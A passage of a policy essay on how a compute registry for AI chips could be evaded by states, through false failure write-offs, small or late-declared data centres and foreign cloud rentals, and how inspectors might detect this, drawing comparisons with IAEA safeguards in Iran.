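Chips are easier to count than uranium gas or powder. Each one is a separate object with its own number, so a count should have no measurement error, like a count of fuel assemblies at a reactor. An owner who hid a registered chip would have to explain its absence. Some chips do fail, so the owner could claim that the hidden chip had failed, as Iran claimed process loss when it wrote off uranium at Isfahan in 1998.

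Suppose a government registers 1,000,000 H100s and falsely records 2% of them as failed. At 35% of their top speed, the rate assumed in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), a study of Chinese training runs, the missing chips could do the following in 90 days:

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 chips

20,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

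7 × 10¹⁸ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than five times the European threshold. The registry would still balance, listing 980,000 working chips and 20,000 failed ones. Inspectors who checked every working chip would find its entry correct.

They could do better by sampling. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose testing one new chip in 1,000 at random for tampering. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised chips, the chance of testing at least one would be:

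1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sampling works even better against a larger fraud. A random sample of 1,000 entries from the example registry would include about 20 of the false write-offs. But the inspectors would learn nothing if the owner could say that a recycler had taken each chip. Iran gave much the same answer about the containers at Turquzabad, and offered a visit to the smelter.

Owners would therefore have to keep failed chips until inspectors had seen them. Inspectors would then need to check only a small sample to detect widespread false reporting. If half of all recorded failures were false, a random sample of ten would contain only genuine failures about once in 1,000 attempts.

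Inspectors would also have to confirm that a dead chip was the one on the list. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers from real Nvidia products to dummy servers. Inspectors can identify a working chip electronically, but they may not be able to do this with a broken one.

### Searching for 20,000 chips

With its share of the server, network and cooling, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the missing chips would draw:

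20,000 × 1.4 kW = 28 MW

Real sites give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW for computing, or 1.2 kW per H100 equivalent before cooling.

The chance of finding an undeclared compute cluster depends on its size and on whether anyone tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller sites have weaker outward signs.

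| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres of at least this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

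A single undisguised 28 MW building would probably stand out. One computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified all those above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also could not rule out that an owner trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which would include the 20,000 in the example. They thought a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

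Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch's public list concentrates on the largest sites, and the group has said it may miss many below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Power records could narrow the search, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding the site could prevent.

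An owner that generated its own power would avoid the grid but might create other evidence, such as exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports NASA satellite measurements of pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the xAI data centre in Memphis. That site has about 770,000 chips and needs nearly 1,000 MW, some 36 times the 28 MW in the example, so the result does not show that a satellite could detect exhaust from a plant that small.

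If the chips never left their declared data centres, the sites would use about 1,400 MW, while the registry would imply 1,372 MW. To notice the 2% difference, inspectors would have to predict the power use of every job very precisely. Baker and colleagues list this kind of prediction as an unsolved problem.

More efficient chips will make hidden data centers harder to find. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW per H100 equivalent. At that rate, a site with the computing power of 20,000 H100s would need only about 9 MW, which is too small for satellites to pick out reliably today.

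### Clusters below the reporting size

A compute registry would need a cut-off to avoid covering every gaming computer, so it would leave some hardware out, just as the reporting rule left out Iran's centrifuge workshops. The American order revoked in 2025 set its cut-off at clusters of about 100,000 H100s, so it would have missed the 20,000 chips in the example. The international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed set much lower cut-offs for monitoring, from 16 H100s to about 1,000.

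Even quite small clusters can now train powerful models. Unemployment Labs estimates that the final training runs of five Chinese models released since April 2026 each used between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for about two to three months. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that a Blackwell B200 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, 2,500 of them could perform:

2,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

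That is above the European threshold. At Colossus 2's average of about 1.3 kW per chip, the cluster would need only a little over 3 MW, so a satellite search would probably miss it.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together. They would therefore track chips instead of buildings, and count all of an owner's small sites together. They also suggest restricting data flow in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128, for example, would have enough bandwidth to answer users' questions but not enough to take part in a larger training run.

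The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. Koopmanschap and Barten found that inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones under a lower limit at greater cost, but the search for hidden sites would fail first.

### Data centres announced late

The owner of a data centre could claim, as Iran did over Fordow, that it was too early to report the site. A registry could prevent this by requiring owners to report a site when they decide to build it, as the modified Code 3.1 does for nuclear facilities.

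It would be much easier to show that a very large data centre had been reported late than that a tunnel had. Construction takes months or years in plain view, and the site needs a power supply, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company announcements, found inconsistencies, and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines and permits alone.

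Epoch AI already publishes estimates of power and computing capacity for the largest sites, based on satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Its estimates cover sites that hold about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. Coverage is limited partly because it chose large, visible sites.

Satellite images show much less about what is inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is hard to determine from above how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but considers the images good enough to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings, in which case there may be no construction to see.

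### Chips outside the authority's control

A civilian ministry that kept a compute registry could know as little about an intelligence agency's data centre as the AEOI may have known about Varamin or Marivan. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for such sites and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear weapons work. Whistleblowers might help too, although smaller sites have fewer staff who could talk.

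A compute registry would face a problem that inspectors in Iran never did, because users can work with chips in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. By Epoch's conversion, these are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, nearly twice the missing stock in the example.

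These rentals were legal under the American rules in force at the time. The chips would appear in the registry of the country that housed them, so China's registry could be complete without them. The host country's registry would reveal such use only if it recorded who rented the chips as well as who owned them. Outsiders cannot easily find out who the renters are. Epoch warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

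### The missing dust

Computing leaves no residue like the uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric. Once a training run has ended and its owner has deleted the files, the chips look like any others.

The nearest equivalent is a trace left in the finished model. Developers begin training by filling the model with random-looking numbers, and the pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 cores and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* in Tom's Hardware. Unemployment Labs searched published models for what remained of the starting numbers and worked out which hardware would reproduce them. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China.

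The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. *SeedPrints*, a separate study, found that traces of a model's starting numbers remain detectable throughout training.

Like the particles in Tehran, these traces give only part of the history. They show what type of chip started the model, but not where the chip was, who owned it, or whether the developer had rented it legally. The training itself may have taken place on other chips, though Unemployment Labs thinks this less likely. The method also works only if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a government hiding a forbidden training run would be unlikely to publish them.

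### Chips that report their own location

Location checks built into the chips could replace some of the missing evidence. In the simplest design, a chip replies to signals from servers in known places, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from each server. But Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake that chip's location.

The American chip industry has given mixed messages about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking rules in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).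 The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. On 30 November the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Congressional leaders have since agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026), but Congress had not passed it by 4 December. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. The department could choose location signals, but it could also accept on-site audits or statements from the companies, and those statements would be self-reports too. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026),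 Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

The bill also applies only to chips sent abroad, so it would not produce a count of the chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

Current checks on exported chips have the same conflict of interest as Iran's reporting did. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to say where the machines are and accept visits. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople from Nvidia or Super Micro, who have an interest in further sales. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

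Technology to check what declared chips are doing is less advanced. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor for adding to existing chips in less than two years, but they expected most other methods to take years of research. All these tools would mainly help inspectors check that declarations were correct, and would do little to reveal a data centre that a government had left out.

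### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, so an agency modelled on the IAEA would copy its form but lack the evidence the IAEA relies on. This objection applies only partly to a compute registry, because inspectors can count chips even if they cannot measure a model's capabilities.

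A registry might miss secret development even if its totals were accurate. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the number of operations in a training run, or the share of computing spent on training, is too coarse a measure to reveal it. On this view, a registry would also need checks on the computing itself, such as compute accounting.

The comparison can also make hidden chips seem useful for longer than they are. Uranium enriched to 60% will be as useful in twenty years as it is today. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a secret stock of H100s soon becomes a small part of what rivals can use. To keep up, a government would have to keep buying chips in secret, and each purchase could expose it. But better algorithms let old chips do more.

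Belfield discusses three other criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". The first is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from advanced AI. One possible answer is that rules can start small. The IAEA's earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments extended them later.

Critics also say that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. This is a good argument against registering models, which anyone can copy, but a much weaker one against registering chips, which are physical objects.

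The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations, and that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. Membership is weak evidence that the system detects cheating, though, because Iran was a member throughout the years of unreported work. The detection record is better evidence. Samples exposed the conversion experiments in Tehran, but inspectors had visited the same nuclear centre for years without learning of them.

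*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. The false write-offs are a good example. A chip has little in common with a kilogram of uranium oxide, but an owner can remove either one from the accounts by falsely recording it as lost.
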